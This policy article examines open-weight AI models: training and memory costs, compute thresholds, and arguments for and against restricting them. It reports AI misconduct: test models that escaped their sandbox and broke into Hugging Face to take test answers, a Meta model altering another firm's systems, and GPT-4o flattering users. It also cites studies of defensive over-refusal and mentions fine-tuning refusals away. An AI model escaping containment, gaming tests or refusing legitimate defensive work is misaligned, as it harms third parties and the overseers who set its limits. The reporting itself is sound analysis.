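# Open-weight AI models and the difficulty of restricting who can train and run them

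## What open-weight models are and what it takes to train and run one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, change and run. Examples include Meta's Llama models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, which means the company keeps the parameters to itself and everyone else sends requests to a hosted service. Open-weight models made up more than half of the foundation models (large models built for many tasks) offered commercially in 2025, according to *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

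People disagree about whether governments should restrict who may train and run open-weight models. Some want no restrictions, some would control only the most capable models, and some want a treaty that caps the size of training runs. Which of these approaches could work depends a good deal on what it takes to train a model, what it takes to run a copy, and who could refuse to help with either.

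### Weights and degrees of openness

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. A number called a weight, or parameter, sets the strength of each connection. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights during training whenever the network makes mistakes. When training ends, the weights are an ordinary file of numbers. Anyone with that file, a fairly short program to run it and enough memory can use the model without anything more from the developer.

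*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. At the first, fully closed, no outsider can use the model. The next three are staged access, hosted access through an app such as a chatbot, and access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. The last two are downloadable weights and full openness. Bengio and colleagues add another level on the closed side, where customers can adapt a model through an API without holding its weights.

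Most developers who publish a model's weights keep back the training code and data, so it is usually wrong to call a downloadable model "open source", as people often do. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved four more exact labels, developed with the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. "Weights Available AI" means weights plus the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use, for instance by country or for commercial purposes. "Open Weights AI" is the same package under a licence without such restrictions. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, or a detailed description of any data that the developer cannot share. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires all the training data to be shared. Few prominent models meet that standard. When volunteers tested models against the Open Source Initiative's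 *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the research models Pythia and OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

These distinctions do not matter much for restricting models. Training data and code help someone study a model or build a similar one from scratch, but nobody needs them to run or adapt the model. The file also works equally well under a restrictive or a permissive licence. Models with any of the four labels therefore count as open-weight.

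### How developers make a model, and how others use it

Developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, filter it and remove duplicates. During pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) while an algorithm adjusts its weights. Pretraining a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing such a model in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

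The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as a multiplication or an addition. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, derive the usual rule. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. That makes six per parameter for every token:

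$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed count that includes the extra computation for long texts.

The hardware offers a second way to the same number. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and training typically achieves 20% to 60% of the peak. At 40%, a run of this size would take about 67 days. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates can thus estimate the compute without seeing the model's design. (Because the H100 is so common, policy papers often give the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed.)

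Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples to change what a model does. Developers use it to turn a raw pretrained model into an assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders use it to adapt a released model to legal drafting or a minority language, or to remove the refusals. It typically needs less than 1% of the pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and it can need far less. By the formula above, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on ten million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the original run. That is about 17 hours of computation for a single H100, although the model is too large to fit on one. Good examples, and people who know how to choose them, are probably scarcer than the compute. Developers' own training after pretraining can use much more compute. Erben and colleagues cite an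 estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute at this stage.

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on reasoning outputs from R1 for roughly $10,000, a figure that excludes the cost of pretraining V3. Distillation requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so anyone with an account can use even a closed model as a teacher.

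Running a model, which people in the field call inference, takes little arithmetic by comparison. One token of output costs about two operations per parameter. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B therefore takes around 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a second of an H100's peak speed. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, use many times more. For most would-be users the first obstacle is memory:

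$$\text{memory for the weights} = \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes one byte or half a byte. It requires little computing but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table applies the formula to three open-weight models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest as of July 2026.

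| Model | Parameters | At 2 bytes | At 1 byte | At half a byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. At half a byte per parameter, gpt-oss-120b fits on one, Llama 3.1 405B needs three (eleven at two bytes), and Kimi K3 needs eighteen. These are minimums, because the software also needs memory for the text it is processing. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only some of the weights are active for any one token. This reduces compute, since only active parameters count in the first formula, but not memory, since the machine normally has to hold all the parameters.

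After training a model, the developer publishes it by uploading the file to a hosting site, where anyone can download it. The best-known site is Hugging Face. Users can then upload derivative models, which are versions they have fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise changed. Many people who use open-weight models never download the file, because cloud companies run the models for them and charge for access.

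### Who could refuse

Each stage depends on somebody else's cooperation to a different degree.

| Stage | What it takes | Who could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Thousands of chips for a large model, trillions of tokens, an expert team, a great deal of money | Chip maker, cloud provider |
| Fine-tuning a released model | A few chips, a small dataset, some skill | Cloud provider, if the chips are rented |
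| Distillation | A stronger model's outputs, plus what fine-tuning takes | The teacher's developer, if the teacher is closed; cloud provider |
| Quantisation | The weights and modest hardware | In practice nobody |
| Publication | The file and an account | The developer, before the first release; hosting site |
| Inference | Enough memory for the weights | Cloud provider; the developer, if the model is closed |

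The parties in the right-hand column have different information. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists this concentrated supply chain among the reasons compute is convenient to regulate. But a chip maker usually knows only who bought a chip, not what the buyer is doing with it. A cloud provider knows more. Erben and colleagues point out that it could use its records to estimate the size of a customer's training run, although regulators may need new legal powers to obtain those records. A hosting site can inspect the file itself. All of them lose their leverage over people who can do without them, such as someone who owns chips instead of renting them from a cloud provider, or who copies the weights from a friend's disk instead of downloading them from Hugging Face.

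### Why governments count training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies (the EU's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP). Regulators care about how dangerous a model is, which compute measures only indirectly. Compute is useful mainly because developers have to plan it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can also check the figure without access to trade secrets, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. Because compute is expensive, a threshold puts the burden on organisations with money. Erben and colleagues consider compute the best available proxy for judging capabilities in advance, and suggest using it to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny.

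Training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Distillation also weakens the threshold. Under the counting rules that Erben and colleagues propose, the compute used to train a teacher model does not count towards the student's total, so a small model can get much of its ability from a very large one and still fall well below the threshold.

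*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. This omission matters more with open weights, because someone who downloads a model can let it reason ten times longer about each problem without doing any training. *Beyond Training* still treats thresholds as a useful first screen for training runs. That seems about right, because thresholds help identify the few organisations carrying out giant runs but are of little use for anything that happens to the model afterwards.

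### Control through an API and control after a download

When a developer offers a model only through its own app or API, every request passes through machines that the developer controls. It can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the governance researcher Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for this kind of release. The developer can also repair or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b,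 which users download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

Governments can also use a developer's control over access to its models. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company suspended access for every customer in order to comply. No developer could carry out such an order against copies on other people's computers. Politicians outside the United States took the episode as a warning about depending on a service that a foreign government can switch off, which is part of the reason open weights appeal there.

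Users who download a model control its safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring). They can leave out a separate filter program and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Hosting sites can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this does not remove the copies people already have.

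Developers of closed models also have incomplete control over how their models are used. Users find prompts that get past the models' refusals, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have broken safeguards through closed developers' own fine-tuning APIs. Thieves could also steal closed weights, although as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers and cut them off much as a closed developer can, but those customers can take the same weights elsewhere.

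### Four acts a rule could target

"Restricting open-weight models" can mean restricting any of four acts, and a rule against one of them may leave the others untouched.

- Training a model from scratch. At the frontier this involves few organisations, large sites and months of work, so a government has a manageable number of parties to deal with. A limit on training does nothing about models that are already in circulation.
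- Adapting a released model. Anyone with a few chips can do this, and most of the people who do it have harmless purposes. A rule would also have to say when a modified model becomes a new one, a question that Erben and colleagues list as unresolved.
- Distributing weights. Before the first release, a rule has one obvious addressee, the developer. After it, everyone with a copy is a potential distributor, and hosting sites are the main parties that an authority can easily reach.
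- Running a model. This can happen on private hardware, out of anyone's sight, and the number of users may be very large. Cloud companies that run models for others are much easier to find.

Different people can train, adapt, distribute and run a model. For example, a hospital might run a downloaded model on its own servers to keep patient records in the building, without training, adapting or distributing anything. The hospital could keep using its copy under a ban on publishing new weights, but not under a ban on running the model.

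## The case for leaving open-weight models unrestricted

Most people who oppose restrictions on open-weight models accept that the models can do harm but think restrictions would do more. Their argument is roughly that people who ignore a restriction would carry on where they are harder to see, while most defenders and outside researchers would obey it. Defenders would then lose tools, researchers would lose the means of inspecting models, and control would become concentrated in a few firms that everyone else has to trust.

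### The letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of this position is an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. It came a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, while US officials were discussing action against Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive shared the letter on 24 July (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). The version on Nvidia's site has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft, which organised the letter, has since closed the list at more than 270.

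Many of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Cloud companies can rent out machines to run models that others paid to train. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has the opposite interest and did not sign. OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain by financial interest, although they gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything.

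The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a released model and modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose prohibition. They ask for computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions". They also want lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying separately.

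Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's site on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that they widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disagrees with the signatories on less than the publicity suggested. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while he wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The difference matters because by the time an open-weight model's harms have been demonstrated, other people already have copies of it.

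### Who obeys a restriction, and where the others go

Amodei and the signatories agree on one version of the first step. He writes that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic made a similar point in June, when the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, the company objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that worried officials.

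The argument is much weaker against a rule that applies before a model's first release, because such a rule falls on the developer and attackers cannot download a model that nobody has published. To defend the argument's first step against such a rule, opponents of restriction have to add that some other developer, probably abroad, will publish an equally good model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this case in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, arguing that a country that bans open models gives up its influence over them while another country becomes the centre of the technology. He has a point, since Chinese companies are publishing strong models every few weeks. But this depends on Beijing continuing to allow it, and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, notes reports that China is considering export controls of its own.

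Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, sets out the second step, often called displacement. He argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to unapproved tools, offshore providers and smuggled hardware, and authorities end up seeing less than before. He offers several indicators:

- US prosecutors dismantled a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.
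- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run quantised models on consumer hardware.
- In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited.

These indicators are weak support for a claim about restricting weights, because none of them compares activity before and after a government restricted weights. The smuggling shows that people evade chip controls, but not how much demand the controls stopped. The number of models on Hugging Face grew while they were almost unrestricted, so restriction cannot explain the growth. The survey is about staff who ignore office policy, a problem an employer could address by running an approved open-weight model in-house. Even where a restriction displaces some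 use, it may still reduce the total, because smuggling and foreign accounts take money and effort.

The June order is a slightly closer test. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, launched its GLM-5.2 model the day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, The Next Web reports. The rise reflects what investors expected customers to do, which is weaker evidence than usage figures. The order also concerned closed models rather than open-weight ones.

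Gomes himself does not want governments to leave open models alone. He proposes building safeguards into chips so that weights can circulate widely while the hardware keeps a verifiable record of large training runs.

### How Hugging Face investigated an intrusion

An incident from the month of the letter illustrates the third step, that defenders lose tools. In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left off the filters it uses in production. The models were supposed to work in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to get them.

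Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion, but the team did not know who was attacking. To analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, they first sent material from it to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

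The team switched to GLM-5.2, which has open weights, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. Using agents built on the model, they reconstructed the timeline, extracted traces that others could use to recognise the attack, identified the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. They estimate that this took hours instead of days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes at length from their later technical account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. GLM-5.2 also helped them decipher most of the payloads that the agent had encrypted. Because the model ran in-house, the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed within the company.

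The Hugging Face case shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a legitimate defender during an attack, and that an open-weight model can do the work instead. A single case does not show how often this happens, and Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it has its own hardware, staff who know models well, and a business built on open models. Even so, the company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

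Another remedy is vetted access, in which the provider relaxes refusals for customers it has checked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme after the incident. But Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that he prefers to work "without asking anyone's permission". Vetting helps only those who enrol before an attack, and they must still send sensitive data to the provider. Governments can also cut off access. When the June order did so, nearly 150 security leaders signed a protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

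Other evidence suggests that such refusals are common. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real requests from a US collegiate competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack). They also refused more often when users said they had authorisation. Developers can presumably reduce these rates without releasing any weights, so the figures support better safeguards at least as much as they support open models.

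Cybersecurity defenders give up little quality by using open-weight models if they choose good ones. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models on threat-detection tasks such as writing a rule that flags an attack. The best open-weight and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on every measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical closed model still beat the typical open-weight model on most measures, for instance by 0.71 to 0.57 on writing a detection query.

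### Whether wide access favours defenders

Attackers can download the same model weights as defenders. The signatories answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as the American vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed showed.

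The signatories' argument is reasonable for cybersecurity, because a defender can use a model to find and fix the same flaw an attacker would find. A copy of the model is much less useful to someone who needs a vaccine made and distributed. The letter's passage on defence covers only cybersecurity, so it does not address Amodei's example. The Hugging Face incident can support either side. Uren opposes an outright ban but expects open-weight models stripped of their safeguards to be capable of a similar hack before long.

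A related view is that society should prepare to withstand misuse and recover from it instead of trying to deny people access. If capable models will spread anyway, it should focus on patching software, preparing for incidents and prosecuting offenders. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, want enforcers to pursue people who misuse models instead of blaming the tools. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reads the Hugging Face incident as evidence against a "walled garden". Hugging Face itself advises having a capable model vetted and running on one's own machines before an attack.

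Resilience takes time to build, though, and some institutions have very little of it. Uren's newsletter reported that Linux's maintainers had disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, probably after people found them with AI. Each fix still has to reach the machines that need it. The same issue reported that a hacker had used valid credentials to get into the systems of Romania's land registry agency and wiped its database and backups, taking its websites and apps down for a week.

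Temporarily denying access can give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applies this principle by giving vetted organisations early use of its cyber models to find and fix flaws. Lambert calls the lag between closed and open models "a total blessing" for similar reasons, although he would rely on the existing lag rather than a ban. He also accepts that cyber abuse might make releases above some level of capability morally grey. Resilience and delay are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is over whether governments should lengthen the delay by law.

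### Inspection and concentration

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, where outsiders read the code, find flaws and fix them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise argues that anyone can scrutinise an open model, whereas only the developer's staff can see inside a closed one.

Open-weight models are only partly comparable to open-source software, because nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights the way a programmer can by reading source code. Outside researchers still benefit from having the weights, since they can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version. Amodei replies that this need not make safeguards easier to develop.

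Researchers who depend on a hosted model can be less sure what they are studying. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts that, when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic silently sent requests to a weaker model if they looked like distillation. After researchers objected, the company apologised and made the switch visible. A provider cannot make such a switch when researchers run their own downloaded copy of a model.

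The last step in the argument, about concentration, follows from the others. The letter's signatories call a small number of closed models "single points of failure", and the June order against Anthropic is a fair example. Whether open weights disperse market power is a separate question, and several of the signatories are among the world's largest companies.

### Marginal risk

Behind much of this argument is a question about baselines. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to what people can already do with closed models and existing tools such as search engines. If a model explains something that any library book explains, its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the answer looks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness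 in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the added risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to determine how much risk open models add for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. According to Ramaswamy and Perault, a US government report later in 2024 also considered this added risk, and recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. The evidence is still poor, and Casper and colleagues described the added risk as unclear in 2026.

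OpenAI applied the idea when it released gpt-oss. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared the model with open-weight rivals from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse requests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and about level with other leading open models. By that measure, the release added little to what open models could already do.

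This result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A version of o3 that never refuses represents the most an attacker could get out of the closed model by evading its safeguards. Real attackers face refusals, monitoring and account closures, so the comparison may understate what open weights add.

Comparing each release with earlier ones creates another problem, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each of ten successive models gives attackers 5% more capability than the best one already available. All ten would pass a test that allows a 5% increase, but the tenth would give attackers 63% more capability than they had at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also cautions that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm may follow.

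Marginal risk does not by itself favour leaving every model unrestricted. Under the same framework, it determines how much scrutiny a release needs. An open model more capable than the best closed models needs intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below that level needs simplified checks.

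## The case for targeted controls on the most capable models

Some opponents of banning open-weight models still want limits on the few that could do great harm. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, and a number of academics and policy analysts. They broadly agree that someone should test the most capable models, open or closed, before release, but they disagree about which models to test, whether a bad result should block a release, and what to do when a developer in another country ignores the result.

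The US government took a step in this direction in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order requiring a framework for testing frontier models before release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by August officials had designed a voluntary review that exempted open-weight models, but were considering including them.

### Anthropic's two fears and three measures

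In the statement of 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei says his greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Publishing weights has little to do with this fear, since Anthropic suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security ministry. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Open weights matter to this second fear because developers lose control of them.

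Barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not take models away from the Chinese army or stop attackers from downloading them. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal.

He proposes three measures instead. First, the United States should stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling. China makes few advanced chips itself, so he expects this to keep its models behind American ones. These restrictions would also reduce the second fear somewhat, because developers beyond the reach of American law would train fewer powerful models. Next, the government should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says brings Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips. How much particular Chinese models owe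 to distillation is disputed. Finally, the government should require every sufficiently capable model to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and exempt less capable models.

Anthropic adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, because an attacker can use a model from any country. Even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. Amodei thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too. But his third measure depends on help from the country that the first two are meant to hold back, and Beijing could reasonably ask for chips in return.

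### Which models to test, and who could block them

The July statement does not define "sufficiently capable" or say what should happen to a model that fails. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June is more specific. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. An independent evaluator would review their assessments.

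A company that stays below both financial limits could train a very capable model and publish the weights without any test. Developers of open-weight models are more likely to stay below the limits than developers of closed ones, because a company that gives its models away may earn little from them. The framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Such a threshold would help if it replaced the financial conditions as well as the compute threshold.

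Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and promptly replace it with one based on capabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above Anthropic's compute threshold but below Google's initial threshold.

The proposals also differ on whether anyone could stop a release. Hassabis wants a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Under his plan, as described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, all frontier models, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers several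 options, including an agency that could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases make it restrict models already in use. The evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal could not block deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

OpenAI has since asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capabilities. But Lehane (2026), writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, warns that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He writes that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier.

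That is a reason to set the threshold high, but not to exempt open-weight models above it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example. During a cybersecurity test, the testing company misconfigured the environment, and Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, sees no sense in letting the newer version skip tests that the older one would face.

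Users can change an open-weight model after it has been tested, so *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that a test of the original reveals little about its derivatives. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models, and that developers should install safeguards even if someone may remove them. That is a fair argument for having safeguards, but a test is still inadequate if it only checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests. MAIAM proposes testing whether the safeguards survive an attempt to train them away, and narrowing access if they don't.

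### Tiered release

Developers can respond to test results with degrees of openness between publishing a model and keeping it closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes making a model as open as its developer can show to be safe. The report notes that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, but the contrast shows how much depended on each company's own judgment.

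Under one proposal for targeted controls, most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as only vetted researchers can use medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, which would let them use the model without getting its weights. A model too dangerous even for these forms of access would not be released. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests.

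MAIAM is stricter and relies less on developers. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The system's highest rating would set its tier, and nobody could publish the weights of a top-tier system. An education model with frontier capabilities would therefore go into the top tier whatever its purpose.

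A verified download lets approved researchers study a powerful model's internals, which a hosted service usually does not. But it depends on every researcher keeping the file secure, because a single leak would make the model publicly available. Medical databases run a similar risk, but a leaked model could also help people write malware. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox seems the better compromise, even if it limits what researchers can do.

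### From test results to restrictions

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes three steps for Chinese models. The US government would first test them and publish the results. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the department withheld the findings for months. The article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year. Next, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would write voluntary standards. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt these first, and federal purchasing rules would include them later. Finally, the government would use the test results to decide which developers, models and uses to restrict. The article argues that restrictions based on published evidence would be more credible to allies and more likely to survive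 in court.

Amodei is concerned with what attackers might do with a model, but *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also addresses what a Chinese model might do to the American company using it. CAISI found Chinese models unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Restricting business use makes much more sense against this danger than against misuse by attackers, because businesses are the potential victims.

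The standards would also measure a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, such as whether it denies the Tiananmen Square massacre, which would make it harder to present the tests as neutral. Another Just Security article, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes testing only for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. It treats the idea that Chinese open models, but not American ones, are too risky as a cover for protectionism.

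### MacCarthy's comparison with guns and copyright

MacCarthy would ban any model that fails its tests. He rejects the objection that only law-abiding companies would comply. Opponents of gun control make the same argument, he says, yet governments have banned guns and made the public safer. Governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child pornography, although some people break those laws. He argues that attackers would need a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud company's servers, both of which are subject to American law. A banned model would still circulate underground, but ordinary users would not want to look for it there.

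His comparison refutes the claim that a ban is useless unless everyone obeys it, but guns and weights spread differently. A gun arms one person at a time, and police take it out of circulation when they confiscate it, whereas a single surviving copy of a model can supply everyone. Copyright is a closer comparison, since films and songs are files too. But film studios can tolerate a good deal of piracy as long as enough people pay, and a government cannot tolerate as much copying of a model that helps someone make a pandemic virus.

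A ban that some people evade can still reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 people would use a model to try to start a pandemic, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If a ban kept the model from 95% of them, the chance would fall to about 5%. These numbers are invented, and the people who evaded a ban would probably be more determined and skilled than those it stopped, so the benefit would be smaller than in this example.

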